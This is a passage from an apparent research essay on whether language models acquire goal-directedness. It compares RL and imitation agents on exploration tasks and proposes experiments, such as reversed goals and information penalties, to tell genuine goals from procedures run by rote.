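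The evidence from the comparison with imitation is stronger. The RL agent solved nine questions that the imitation agent could not, while the imitation agent solved only one that the RL agent could not. A difference this large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. Copying an expert also made the model's searches much less varied. The imitation agent tried about 15 different sequences of searches per question, compared with 40 for the starting model and 45 for the RL agent.

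On balance, the evidence suggests that pretraining and instruction tuning supply much of the ability to learn from results, but the tendency to seek out those results is weak until something strengthens it. Under Everitt and colleagues' definition, this weakness is a deficit of goal-directedness, not capability.

### A goal or a procedure

A model that explores well after training may still have no goal. UCB is a short calculation that a model can carry out mechanically. Demonstration fine-tuning and the method of Lee and colleagues can both teach a model to explore, although neither rewards it for the payoffs it obtains. Failure to explore well also does not prove that a model lacks a goal.

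Neither measure of goal-directedness would detect that a model runs UCB by rote. On familiar bandits, such a model uses its abilities fully, so Everitt and colleagues' measure would be close to 1. The hypothesis that it pursues reward would also predict most of its choices, so it would score well on MacDermott and colleagues' measure. MacDermott and colleagues recognise that their score describes behaviour only in observed situations. To separate true goals from apparent ones, they suggest changing the situation and checking whether the goal still predicts what the system does.

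One such change is to reverse the goal. In the five-arm example from the first section, arm 4 has the highest average and arm 0 the lowest. If the prompt asks for the lowest possible total, a model that pursues the stated goal should choose arm 0, while one that runs UCB with C = 0.5 by rote will still choose arm 4. The researcher should also ask the model which arm looks worst. If it cannot identify that arm, training may have damaged its understanding of the request, and its choice would not be evidence about its goals.

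Changing the number of remaining steps, as the previous section proposed, would also distinguish the two. In the same example, a model that runs UCB with C = 2 by rote would pick arm 0 even on the last step, when it can no longer use the information.

Adding a penalty for gathering information gives the sharpest prediction. In the example of the gold and the tiger, opening a door at random yields an average reward of −45, and listening first leads to the gold, which yields 10. If listening carries a penalty of c, it is better than opening a door at random as long as 10 − c is greater than −45, which means c is below 55. A model that has merely learned to listen before opening a door will still listen when the penalty is 60. It might also listen when the prompt has already said where the tiger is.

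Arghal and colleagues ran a similar test by leaving a key in a maze without a door. GPT-OSS-20B picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Its behaviour in most runs was consistent with the single goal of reaching the exit, but the key sometimes drew it off course. Researchers should probably expect a similar mixture from trained explorers.

A model could pass all these tests by learning a larger procedure that accounts for the stated goal, the remaining steps and what it must give up to get information. On Dennett's view, such a model has a goal, because no simpler description predicts its behavior as well. Those who want more than accurate prediction can look inside the network. Arghal and colleagues trained probes that recovered a rough map of the maze from the model's internal activity, including the positions of the model and the exit,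 and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. In a model that plays bandits, one could look for internal representations of each arm's estimated value, the uncertainty of that estimate and the number of steps left, then alter them and see whether the model's choices change accordingly.

### Where in training to look for goals

The case that pretraining does not give models goals is strongest when exploring carries no penalty and the model's own output identifies the better action. For example, models stop measuring blocks after writing that they should continue. A model with a full summary of its results can do worse than chance. These failures also resemble what text prediction would produce, such as repeating whatever is already in the prompt. Even a clumsy agent that cared about reward would fail this way less often.

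People who suspect that pretraining produces goals can reply that the experiments only tested whether models adopt a goal given in a prompt, usually after instruction tuning and often without time to reason. A model could have picked up other goals from its data, or the ability to play characters with goals, and neither would make it explore well in a game with coloured buttons. If a little training or a different way of sampling is enough to change the behaviour, what pretraining left out may be easy to add.

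Both positions imply that we should look first for goals in the stages after pretraining. Rewarding a model for outcomes over many steps encourages it to seek information, which training it to predict text does not. The frontier models that now plan experiments almost as well as a purpose-built program have had a lot of this reward training, so their success is not evidence about pretraining either. Their success does make the later stages more important to monitor, and Everitt and colleagues suggest tracking goal-directedness during training.

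The missing experiment would test a single model at several stages: the base model, the instruction-tuned version and several points during RL. Each version would play the horizon task as a text to complete, with and without room to reason, and with larger stakes than in the original. If only the later versions explored more when more choices remained, then later training added the tendency. If the base model already did so when the prompt described a skilled player, the tendency came from pretraining and later training only made it the default.
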